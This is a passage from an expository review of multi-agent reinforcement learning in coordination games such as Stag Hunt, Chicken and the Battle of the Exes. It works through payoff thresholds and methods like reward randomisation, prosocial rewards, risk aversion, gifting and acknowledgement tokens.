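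In what researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*, a learner judges an action by its average result with a partner that is still exploring, and so undervalues actions that work well only if the partner responds precisely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes several remedies, all of which replace the average with something closer to the best result. A learner may start with high estimates, raise them faster than it lowers them, or ignore some of the worst outcomes.

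Pareto Actor-Critic, the method of Christianos and colleagues, goes further and assumes that the partner will do whatever is best for the learner. This assumption is reasonable only in games where the same outcome is best for everyone, as in Stag Hunt. Their example has R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. Against a random partner, stag yields 2 on average and hare 2.5, so an ordinary learner moves towards hare. If the learner assumes a helpful partner, it expects 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so it moves towards stag.

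Agents trained with the method earned close to the maximum reward in the foraging task. In another task, two agents had to push a boulder together and received a small penalty whenever one pushed alone. The method's agents lost reward for the first half of training because they kept trying despite the penalties, but they ended with the highest returns.

Optimism about a partner does not help an agent find a joint action it has never tried. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this problem for large groups, estimating that ten agents on a 20×20 grid could face 10²⁶ states, far too many to explore. Their method would therefore be a useful test in the three versions where the agents of Yasir and colleagues foraged. If agents using the method learned to hunt, unreliable partners had made hunting look worse than it is. If they still foraged, they probably caught the stag too rarely to learn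 from it.

Recent work also finds that agents struggle to coordinate even when they share rewards, so distrust of a selfish partner can't explain the difficulty. In the matrix games of *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), a penalty for miscoordination sharply reduced the success of every comparison method, but a method that let each agent's action depend on the others' kept working. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a grid where stags and hares move at random, at least two agents must catch a stag on the same step, and a failed attempt lowers the whole team's reward. Agents learned from fewer samples when the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, evaluated them jointly.

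### Searching for a useful curriculum

Curriculum designers usually know what they want agents to discover. Yasir and colleagues, for example, knew that plants were the distraction, so they made them worthless. Tang and colleagues instead developed a method that searches for a helpful change.

Their game, Monster-Hunt, also takes place on a 5×5 grid. Each agent earns a reward of 5 for catching the monster together, loses 2 for meeting it alone, and earns 2 for eating an apple. The monster always approaches the nearest agent, and anything agents catch or eat reappears elsewhere, so an episode can include many catches. For a single encounter, p* is 4/7, or about 0.57. Ordinary PPO did not find the best strategy, and neither did PPO with shared rewards, several runs from different starting points, or bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states.

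An approaching stag made hunting easier to learn in Yasir and colleagues' game, where the threshold p* was only 0.12. The failure in Monster-Hunt suggests that risk can be an obstacle when the threshold is much higher, though the two games also differ in other ways.

The method of Tang and colleagues has three steps.

1. Draw random values between −5 and 5 for a joint catch, an apple and a lone encounter, and train a pair of agents with those rewards. Repeat this with many sets of values.
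2. Test every pair under the original rewards and keep the best.
3. Continue training that pair under the original rewards.

One useful set of values was 5, 0 and 0, which removes the penalty and makes apples worthless, as in the curriculum of Yasir and colleagues. Another was 5, 0 and 2, which rewards an agent even for meeting the monster alone. Some pairs trained with altered rewards stood together in one corner and waited for the monster. After the third step, agents met and then walked towards the monster together, which was faster than waiting. The full method found this faster strategy in all three repetitions.

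Tang and colleagues also proved how much the search can help in a matrix game. If hare is risk-dominant and two gradient learners start at random, they reach stag with probability at most 1 − p*². With R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1, this upper bound is about 27% when a lone hunter's payoff is −5, and 2% when it is −100. Training on N sets of random payoffs finds stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, however harsh the original penalty. With ten sets, that probability is over 99%.

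A designer can also guide agents without changing their rewards. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) attach a logic program to each learner. The program makes an action less likely in proportion to the chance that it breaks a rule. They report better cooperation across several games, including Stag Hunt and a gridworld version of it. But the designer has to know beforehand which behaviour the rule should favour.

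### Chasing a pig in Minecraft

A learner has a much easier task when its partner already knows how to hunt. In 2017 Microsoft held a contest based on Pig Chase, a stag hunt inside the video game Minecraft. Two players who corner a pig get 25 points each, a player who leaves through a gate gets 5, and players lose 1 point for every step. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) names HogRider, an agent designed for this game, as a champion of the contest.

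In *Learning to Maximize Return in a Stag Hunt Collaborative Scenario*, Nica, Berariu and colleagues describe another entry, which learned by trial and error. Minecraft was too slow for the millions of games this required, so they built a simplified copy that could run 1,024 games at once. They then continued training in Minecraft for six hours. Only one player learned. Its partner was a program that pursued the pig by the shortest route in 70% of games, and in the rest the partner moved at random.

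The learner averaged 13.43 with the competent partner and 0.42 with the random one. Leaving never yields more than 5, so the learner must have caught the pig in at least 42% of games with the competent partner. Nica and colleagues also found that agents trained with a mixture of partners did nearly as well with each kind as agents trained only with that kind, which suggests that they recognised which kind of partner they had and adapted.

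This success does not show which obstacle stopped Yasir and colleagues' agents, because a competent partner removes both. The learner has little reason to doubt such a partner, and joint catches are common from the start. Pig Chase is also more forgiving. An agent that reaches the pig first can wait for its partner, losing 1 point per step, and one that sees its partner wandering aimlessly can still leave.

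Agents that all start from scratch can also learn to hunt together. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui et al. trained simulated predators that could only link events with rewards. The predators came to work together because the prey was hard to catch alone and they shared the food after a successful hunt. In Yasir and colleagues' gridworld, by contrast, each agent could easily reach a plant without help.

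## Who gives way in spatial versions of Chicken

In spatial versions of Chicken, two players have to avoid meeting, whereas stag hunters have to reach the same square together. Under simple learning rules, two separate learners should become one hawk, which goes ahead, and one dove, which gives way, because a small difference between them grows. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found this split in a gridworld where two agents had to cross each other's path.

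### Crossing paths

Each of the two agents starts at one edge of a 64×64 grid and has to reach the opposite edge. An agent gets a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. Each has its own deep Q-network, which takes both agents' current and recent positions as input. The agents face each other in one layout and cross paths at a right angle in the other.

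In both layouts, one agent learned to walk straight to its goal. The other learned to step aside when they faced each other, and to wait for the first to pass when their paths crossed. Since the starting positions are symmetric, Reddi and Vinnicombe attribute the roles to luck. Whichever agent finds the reward first shortens its route to a straight line, and the other learns to avoid that agent.

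The payoff table has three values: r_s for going straight past an agent that avoids, r_a for avoiding, and r_d for a collision, with r_s > r_a > r_d. So T = r_s and P = r_d, while R and S both equal r_a, because avoiding earns the same reward whatever the other agent does. Like Chicken, the game has greed without fear, and it has the same two equilibria. But 2R is less than T + S, because only one agent needs to detour, and a second detour wastes time. The pair therefore does best in a single crossing when one agent goes straight and the other avoids.

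Suppose r_s is 10, r_a is 8 and r_d is −20. The hawk gets 10 and the dove 8. If both instead chose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, each would go straight one time in fifteen and expect a payoff of 8, the same as the dove gets. Taking turns as the hawk would give each an average of 9.

Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report the size of the rewards, the learning curves or how many times they trained the agents, so it is unclear how reliably the split occurs. They could have tested the role of luck by training one agent alone first and checking whether it always became the hawk. In Melting Pot's eight-player Chicken, trained agents did not settle into fixed roles.

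### A larger and a smaller prize

Agents' positions and movements on a map can also indicate who should yield. An agent that is one step closer to a crossing can pass first, and an agent that sets off early shows the other where it is heading. Moving first is like disabling the steering wheel in the driving version of Chicken, but it is a weaker commitment because the agent can still stop or turn. It also has no effect on a partner that has not learned to react to the other agent's moves.

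Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, tested how much people gain from seeing each other move. In their game, the "Battle of the Exes", two former partners each want to visit one of two coffee shops without meeting. Pairs of people recruited online moved on a screen towards two targets, one worth 1 cent and the other 2 or 4 cents. If one player reached a target while the other was close to it, neither got anything. Otherwise, one got the larger prize and the other got the smaller. Some pairs chose their targets simultaneously before moving and could not change course, while others could change course at any time. Each pair played 50 or 60 rounds.

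Heading for the larger prize corresponds to hawk and heading for the smaller one to dove. With prizes of 4 and 1, T is 4 and S is 1, but R and P are both 0, because players who meet at the same prize get nothing, even if both yielded. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each goes for the larger prize 80% of the time, and together they earn 32% of the available money. With prizes of 2 and 1, they earn 44%.

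Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, simulated robots playing the same game, with 50 pairs in each condition. At the start of a round, an actor-critic learner chooses to pursue the larger prize, pursue the smaller one, or commit to neither. Its only input is whether it got the larger prize, the smaller prize or nothing in the previous round. In the real-time version, built-in reflexes also steer the robot towards prizes and away from the other robot.

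Both studies used three measures. *Efficiency* is the share of the available money that a pair earned. *Fairness* is the number of larger prizes won by the less successful player, divided by the number won by the other. *Surprisal* measures how hard it is to predict one round from the one before, so a low value means stable behaviour.

| Players | Prizes | Can change course? | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
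|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 and 2 | No | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| People | 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| People | 1 and 4 | No | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| People | 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Agents | 1 and 2 | No | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Agents | 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Agents | 1 and 4 | No | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Agents | 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |

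People met at the same target much less often when they could change course. Being able to change course made them less predictable with prizes of 1 and 2, but more predictable with prizes of 1 and 4. Hawkins and Goldstone explain that people can settle each round as it happens when little is at stake, but develop a convention when more is at stake. Hawkins and Goldstone also measured how long both players kept heading for the larger prize before one gave up. These disputes were longer at first with prizes of 1 and 4 than with prizes of 1 and 2, but shorter after about a fifth of the experiment.

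The payoffs may explain the early disputes. A player who always yields gets 1 cent per round and loses that cent whenever it challenges the other player and they clash. If the challenge leads to taking turns, the player gains 1.5 cents per round on average when the larger prize is 4 cents, but only 0.5 when it is 2. The player therefore recovers the 3 cents lost in three clashes after two rounds of taking turns in the first case and six in the second.

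The agents also did much better in real time. When they could not change course, their efficiency was slightly below the 0.5 that two players would reach by tossing coins. The learner alone and the reflexes alone each reached about 0.5, so the agents needed both to score highly. Freire and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the human data, so its close match to people is weak evidence that people work the same way. Unlike Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents, these agents did not have to learn to avoid each other.

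### Taking turns or always yielding

An average fairness of 0.69 could come from pairs in which one player won the larger prize 29 times and the other 20 times, or from a mixture of pairs that took turns and pairs in which one player nearly always won it. Freire and colleagues show an example of both turn-taking and dominance by one player among their agents. Surprisal is low for both conventions, so telling them apart requires fairness as well as surprisal.

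Agents can take turns or keep fixed roles by remembering only the last result. To take turns, an agent goes for the prize it didn't win last time. To keep fixed roles, it repeats its last choice. After a clash, both agents remember the same result, so chance or movement has to determine which one gives way.

Some pairs used a third convention, in which one player always went to the top target and the other to the bottom. The larger prize appeared at a random end in each round, so both players could see from its position who would get it. This convention was more common among pairs who could not change course. Freire and colleagues' learner could not adopt it because the learner chose between prizes rather than places.

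According to *MAD Chairs* (2025), taking turns and fixed roles, which it calls a "caste" strategy, are both self-sustaining, and either can maximise the average win rate in two-player Chicken. Taking turns requires more memory in a larger group because players must track who is owed a turn.

Agents that cannot observe whose turn it is are left with fixed roles. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs, without a map. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced. With R = 0, S = −2, T = 5 and P = −10, taking turns would have given each agent an average of 1.5 per round, more than the 0 from mutual dove. Instead, one agent in each pair came to dominate the other, and the groups formed pecking orders. Dominance weakened as noise hid the opponent's identity more often.

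Memory makes turn-taking possible, but agents may still fail to learn it. In the Honey-Jar Game from *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), agents approach a single prize step by step, in view of each other. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If all the agents arrive together, as in any two-agent tie, none gets anything. If only some of them arrive together, each of those gets a reduced reward. Some Q-learners saw only the agents' positions, while others also saw who had won the last round. Every round starts from the same positions, so agents that see only positions and follow fixed, deterministic rules must produce the same result every time. *The Coordination Gap* nevertheless says that either kind of learner could represent perfect turn-taking.

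In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) measure turn-taking between two agents mainly by scoring every two consecutive rounds. The score is 1 if each agent won one round, 0.25 if the same agent won both, and less if there was a collision. Agents that moved at random scored 0.49, while Q-learners scored about 0.32, with or without memory of the last winner. They report that pairs of Q-learners end in a monopoly, where one agent always wins. A monopoly scores below random play even without collisions, but these Q-learners also earned less over the run, 67% of the available reward compared with 82% for random agents.

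Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the learners fail because an agent that gives way benefits only in a later round, and because all agents stop exploring at the same time. The payoffs probably contribute too. In a pair, an agent gets 0 whether it gives way or collides, so it has less reason to give way than a player of Chicken or the Battle of the Exes. The results come from one set of learning parameters.

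Counting wins cannot show whether agents take turns regularly. Agents A and B each win four times whether the order of wins is ABABABAB or ABBAABBA. The second paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues introduces a measure that also uses the waits between an agent's wins, and it scores these sequences 1 and 0.89 respectively. Both sequences give each agent the same total payoff in Chicken, so the difference matters only if long waits are harmful.

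People can form conventions without watching each other. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, 10 of the 20 pairs who could not see each other in the first session formed a convention, as did 9 of the 20 who could. After the groups swapped conditions, all 10 conventions formed without visual access survived, but 3 of the 9 formed with it did not. This fits the idea that people who can see each other rely partly on reacting in the moment.

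### Hawks from separate runs

Reddi and Vinnicombe did not pair agents from different training runs. Their payoff table implies that two agents that had learned to go straight would collide, and two that had learned to wait would lose time. The waiting agents might also block each other, since neither had trained with a partner that waits.

Suppose every run produces one hawk and one dove, and an experimenter pairs agents picked at random from two different runs. Half of these pairs contain a hawk and a dove. In the Chicken matrix of Leibo and colleagues, the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2, the same as if both players tossed coins. With the crossing payoffs of 10, 8 and −20, it falls from 9 to 1.5. Two hawks that continue to learn may recover, because each collision makes going straight less attractive, but they will keep colliding if their policies are fixed.

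Researchers can check for this problem by pairing every trained policy with every other and recording what each pair earns. *ConventionPlay* (2026) calls the resulting table a cross-play matrix and uses it to identify conventions, treating policies as compatible if their joint return is high.

In a traffic game from *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost 5 points for hitting each other. Twenty separate runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A newcomer has to learn only one rule, which is the same for everyone. Fixed roles are harder to carry from one group to another. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups, which formed 248 different hierarchies, so an agent's rank in one group does little to predict its rank in another.

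Rachum and colleagues also placed two trained agents from one group among four untrained ones. The newcomers' relationships with each other typically matched 80% of those in the original group, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trained agents always played hawk against those they had dominated, which punished newcomers for not giving way. The experiment did not mix trained agents from different groups, so two agents that were both used to dominating everyone never met. If both kept playing hawk, each would get −10.

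Agents trained separately sometimes learn compatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers in five separate runs and found that drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run. Roads and lanes may have provided cues that an empty grid lacks.

Differences between the players can make agreement harder. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that separately train agents to bargain for them. One of its examples is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game that *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) treats as equivalent to the Battle of the Exes with choices made in advance. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing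 if they differ. When an agent trained to maximise the total plays one trained to favour equality, the first chooses Bach, the second chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing. In a symmetric game, a shared coin toss would be an obvious fair solution.

Stastny and colleagues found that agents able to switch between such principles cooperated more. But an agent that adapts to its partner can be exploited. In Chicken, it would give way to any partner that never does.

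## Changing rewards and attitudes to risk

Designers can train an agent on rewards that differ from the game's own. They can add part of the partner's reward to the agent's, change the payoffs for part of training, penalise uncertain outcomes, or let agents reward each other. Researchers have tried all of these methods in Stag Hunt. Several work well there but leave an agent open to exploitation in Chicken.

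### Weighing the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on the utility

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\, r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $r_j$ its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1/2 gives both rewards equal weight. They proved that in any Stag Hunt where a lone hare hunter does at least as well as two hare hunters (T ≥ P), a higher α for either player enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting.

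The proof recalculates the threshold p*. A prosocial agent that hunts stag alone has a utility of (1 − α)S + αT instead of S, because it counts some of its partner's hare. If it takes a hare while the partner waits at the stag, its utility is (1 − α)T + αS instead of T. With these values, the threshold becomes

$$p^*(\alpha) = \frac{(P-S)-\alpha(T-S)}{(R-T)+(P-S)}.$$

The minimum probability of the partner hunting stag that makes stag the better choice falls steadily as α, the weight on the partner's reward, rises. It reaches zero at α = (P − S)/(T − S). Above that value, hunting stag is the best choice whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt matrix of Leibo and colleagues, that value is 1/3.

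One prosocial agent is then enough for both agents to hunt stag, because a selfish partner learns to hunt stag when it keeps meeting a stag hunter. The prosocial agent also receives a payoff of 4, so a designer who cares only about that agent's own payoff has a reason to make it prosocial.

In Chicken, the same weighting with α = 1/2 makes an agent indifferent between being the only cooperator and being the only defector, because it gives equal weight to the same two rewards in both cases.

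| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Best action when α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, Leibo and colleagues | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | Stag, whatever the partner does |
| Chicken, Leibo and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Dove, whatever the partner does |
| Chicken, Melting Pot | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | The opposite of the partner's action |

In the Chicken matrix of Leibo and colleagues, two prosocial agents both play dove and get 3 each. But if one agent is selfish, its best reply to a partner that always plays dove is hawk, which gives the selfish agent 4 and the prosocial agent 1.

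In Melting Pot's Chicken, a hawk and a dove together earn 7 and two doves earn 6, so a prosocial agent, which maximises the pair's total reward, still does best when exactly one of them plays hawk. It plays dove more readily than a selfish agent, because hawk is its better choice only if its partner plays dove more than 7/8 of the time, compared with 1/2 for a selfish agent. If a prosocial and a selfish agent start with random probabilities of playing dove, and each adjusts its own in proportion to the slope of its expected utility, the prosocial agent becomes the dove from about 80% of starting points. It then earns 2 while its partner earns 5.

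### When equal weight is not enough

If a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, T equals P and the formula gives α = 1, so only an agent that ignored its own reward entirely would be willing to hunt stag however unlikely its partner was to join. Giving equal weight to its own reward and its partner's still halves the threshold. In the harsher Stag Hunt described earlier, where a shared stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 2 and hunting stag alone gives −5, p* falls from 0.7 to 0.35.

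Suppose again that two learners start with random probabilities of hunting stag and follow the slope of their expected utility. In this game, they end up hunting stag together if their starting probabilities add up to more than the sum of their two thresholds.

| Prosocial agents | Sum of thresholds | Chance of ending at stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 18% |
| One | 1.05 | 45% |
| Both | 0.70 | 76% |

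Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix experiments also used payoffs with T equal to P. Making one agent prosocial improved the results of policy-gradient learners almost as much as making both prosocial, but it did not guarantee that the agents would hunt stag together.

They then placed five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action to play against all its neighbours and received the average payoff. On a star network, where four outer agents each played only the agent in the centre, making the centre prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. An outer agent on the star should hunt stag if the centre does, because the centre is its only partner. In the connected group, one stag hunter is only a quarter of another agent's partners. That is below the threshold p*, which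 was at least 1/2 whenever a lone hunter earned nothing or lost points.

Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in the *weakest-link game*. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. When A is above 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, and the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5.

A calculation suggests why caring about the others helps so little. If the other four agents choose at random, all of them choose 5 only once in 1,296 times, so an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 gains on average only if A exceeds 1,296. If the agent instead gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the benefit of a higher minimum is still A, because everyone gains A. Only the agent bears the extra effort, so the weight on that effort falls from 1 to 0.6, and A must still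 exceed about 780.

### Prosocial agents on a grid

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested three games on a 5×5 grid.

- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In Harvest, which is not the apple game of the same name, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whoever picks it, so waiting pays if the partner waits too.
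- In Escalation, both agents get 1 each time they step together onto a lit square, and the next square then lights up. If one agent stops, the game ends and the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

Prosocial rewards helped in all three games and in a version of Escalation built from Atari Pong. In Escalation, the results changed gradually with the size of the penalty and the number of prosocial agents, because a pair can settle on a streak of any length. If the penalty is 0.9 times the length of the streak, then after ten steps a selfish agent that considers only the next step should continue if the probability that its partner will continue is above 0.9. For an agent that weights its own and its partner's rewards equally, the threshold is 0.45.

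One prosocial agent made a clear difference in Harvest but little in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they learn that waiting earns more reward. Once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, so a joint catch requires the other agent to wander onto the same square at the right time. Early in training, the agent being chased usually meets the stag alone. Even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag, because weighting its partner's reward equally with its own only halves the penalty. If both agents are prosocial, the one not being chased also counts its partner's loss and so has a reason to help.

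Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a version in which the stag ran away. The agents never learned to hunt it, because they hardly ever reached it together while exploring. Prosocial rewards lower the confidence an agent needs in its partner, but even with them, agents cannot learn a joint action they have not yet tried.

### Changing the payoffs for a while

A prosocial agent keeps its altered utility permanently. In the reward randomisation of Tang and colleagues, described earlier, agents train under random payoffs only temporarily, and the best pair finishes training under the true payoffs. Tang and colleagues treat reward sharing as a special case of their method.

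Randomizing the payoffs has a large advantage over restarting training when hunting alone is heavily penalized. In the earlier example, where a lone hunter gets −100 and ordinary learners reach stag at most 2% of the time, a designer would need roughly 230 attempts or more for a 99% chance of success. With random payoffs, about ten are enough. In a quarter of random tables, stag is the better action whatever the partner does. Another quarter reward matching the partner, and by symmetry half of those runs end at stag. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 3/8, slightly below the 0.4 in the theorem of Tang and colleagues.

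They also tested the method in a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround small cells that would escape from either alone, but they must stay close together to do this, which gives the larger agent a chance to eat its partner. Ordinary learners sometimes hunted together at first. After one had eaten the other by accident and collected a large reward, they became aggressive and eventually hunted apart.

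In the version where losing mass carries no penalty, ordinary pairs averaged 3.3 points and pairs trained with the full method averaged 8.9. When agents earned nothing for eating each other, selfish rewards were a better starting point than prosocial (fully shared) rewards, with scores of 6.0 and 5.1 under the true payoffs. When agents shared rewards and still earned points for eating a partner, the smaller agent waited in a corner to be eaten, which benefited the pair but ended its own game.

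A temporary change to the rewards suits Stag Hunt because two agents that hunt stag have no reason to switch when the original payoffs return. In Chicken, either of two doves would gain by becoming a hawk, so further training on the original payoffs would turn them into one hawk and one dove. A designer who wants two doves would have to keep the altered rewards or stop training before the original ones return.

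### Avoiding uncertain payoffs

Waiting for a stag is a gamble, so an agent's attitude to risk should affect whether it hunts. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* trains agents that penalise uncertainty about their partner's actions. For an action with payoff u, one such measure is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda u}\right].$$

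When λ is close to zero, this measure is close to the average payoff, and as λ grows, it gives more weight to the worst outcomes. In the study's Stag Hunt, the rewards are 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. An agent that compares stag and hare by this measure prefers stag when the probability that its partner hunts stag is above 1/(1 + e^(−2λ)). This threshold is 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent and 0.88 when λ is 1.

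On the 9×9 grid, the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned a combined 20 points or so per episode, while the least risk-averse pairs chose stag and earned almost 60. (A higher value of the study's symbol for risk aversion means more aversion in one of its two parts, theory and experiments, and less in the other.) The payoffs explain only part of the gap, because two stag hunters earn twice as much per meeting as two hare hunters. Unless one risk-averse agent often hunted stag while the other hunted hare, these pairs must also have met less often, even though the hares were closer to where they started.

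Caution helped when the partner sometimes took a fixed, useless action. Risk-averse agents kept most of their original return, while the return of stag hunters fell sharply. However, comparing the share of return that agents keep favours those that started with low returns. An agent that keeps all of 20 points still has less than one that keeps 40% of 60, or 24 points. The experiments also used only one training run per setting.

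Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, agree that penalising uncertain payoffs makes hunting less likely. Their Stag Hunt has harsher payoffs (5, 2 and −5) and a threshold of 0.70, which rises to 0.87 if an agent subtracts half the standard deviation from each action's average payoff. They therefore leave the payoffs unchanged and adjust how much an agent learns from hunting.

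The method modifies a policy-gradient learner that compares each payoff with b, the average of its past payoffs. The learner makes its chosen action more likely if the payoff was above b and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. It also estimates p̂, how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag, but not after hunting hare, it divides the difference by 1 + βp̂(1 − p̂), so it learns less from a stag hunt when its partner is hard to predict.

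Ganguly and colleagues say that with β = 1 this lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, but the formula in their theorem lowers it only to 0.68. Under the update rule, the effect depends on how well the agent has been doing.

| Average past payoff, b | Threshold with β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 5, as after steady joint hunting | 0.63 |
| 2, as after steady hare hunting | 0.70 |
| 0, as after many failed hunts | 0.74 |

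An agent used to getting 5 receives less than it expects from both a failed hunt and a hare, and the method reduces only the first shortfall. The method can therefore help a successful pair get through a period of erratic behaviour, which is its stated purpose. But an agent with a bad record needs more confidence that its partner will hunt the stag than it would without the method, because the method shrinks the amount by which a successful hunt exceeds its expectations.

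In the main experiment, agents with β = 1 kept hunting stag against an opponent whose probabilities were drawn at random in every round, while ordinary PPO agents hunted about 63% of the time. The β = 1 agents' persistence may not be a success. If the random draws favoured neither action, the opponent hunted stag half the time, and with the payoffs above, hunting would earn 0 on average and taking the hare 2. An agent that kept hunting would then be ignoring good evidence that the hare pays more.

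Penalising uncertain payoffs makes a hunter switch to hare sooner, which helps it avoid the mistake of relying on a partner that has become unreliable for good. Learning less from failed hunts prevents the opposite mistake, which is to switch when the partner is only exploring and will soon return to the stag, and so destroy a good equilibrium. A hunter that has just been left alone at the stag cannot tell whether its partner has become unreliable or is only exploring.

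Neither study tests Chicken. Ganguly and colleagues apply their formula to a game they call Chicken, but with payoffs of 4, 2 and −1, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so the game is another Stag Hunt.

In a real Chicken game, caution should favour cooperation, because hawk is the riskier choice. With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, a dove gets 3 against a dove and 1 against a hawk, while a hawk gets 4 against a dove and 0 against a hawk. By the measure above with λ = 1, hawk looks better only if the partner plays dove more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral agent. A population of such cautious agents would settle at about 95% doves and earn 2.95 each on average, compared with 2 for risk-neutral agents. A single cautious agent facing a risk-neutral partner would usually become the dove and get 1.

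### Gifts

Agents can also change each other's rewards. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each agent add a gift to its action. The giver loses 10 points and the partner gains 10, so the gift doesn't change their combined reward.

In a single round, giving always lowers the giver's payoff and brings nothing in return. Wang and colleagues proved that no agent gives at an equilibrium and that the option to give leaves the original game's equilibria unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come during training, before the agents learn to stop giving.

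Pairs of deep Q-networks trained on each game from 1,024 random starting points. A shared stag was worth 2 and a hare 1, while the payoff for hunting a stag alone varied.

| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Joint hunting without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty. They did slight harm in the mildest game, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because two extra actions make exploration harder. Even with gifts, roughly four pairs in five failed to hunt together.

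They attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. This explanation is hard to accept for a single round, because the partner chooses its gift without seeing the receiver's action, so the gift adds as much on average to foraging as to hunting.

Their analysis of gradient learners allows another explanation. Suppose each agent hunts without a gift 40% of the time and chooses each of the other three options (foraging without a gift, hunting with one and foraging with one) 20% of the time. The partner then hunts 60% of the time. If the reward for hunting alone is −6, a hunter expects −1.2 and a forager 1, so an ordinary learner would move towards foraging. But giving a gift lowers an agent's reward so much that both options without gifts are better than average. A policy-gradient learner strengthens an option in proportion to how often it already chooses it, so hunting without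 a gift gains more than foraging without one (1.25 against 1.06). Dropping the gifts can therefore move a pair past the threshold if it already leans towards hunting. It is unclear whether something similar happens in deep Q-networks.

### Acknowledgements

Mutual acknowledgement token exchange (MATE) makes the extra reward depend on how both agents are doing. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a two-step handshake.

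1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its partner a token, which adds to the partner's reward.
2. The partner checks whether it is also doing at least as well as expected, counting the token. If so, it sends a positive token back. If not, it sends a negative one.

Sending a token, unlike giving a gift, doesn't reduce the sender's own reward. An agent that gains by making its partner worse off receives a negative reply, which acts as a penalty.

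Suppose each token is worth 1 and, in the simplest version, an agent expects its average reward so far. In Chicken, let that average be 2.5. Two doves get 3 each, so both send tokens and both receive positive replies, which brings each to 5. A hawk facing a dove gets 4 and sends a token. The token raises the dove's reward from 1 to 2, still below 2.5, so the dove's reply lowers the hawk's reward to 3. Against a dove, playing hawk now yields 3 and playing dove yields 5, so there is no longer an incentive for greed. In Stag Hunt with an average of 2, the same rules give R = 6, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 1, which lowers p* from 1/2 to zero.

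The result depends on the rewards the agents are used to. If two hare hunters average a reward of 1, they are satisfied with 1 and send each other tokens, and p* returns to 1/2. A more demanding version of the protocol also counts the future reward an agent expects from its new situation.

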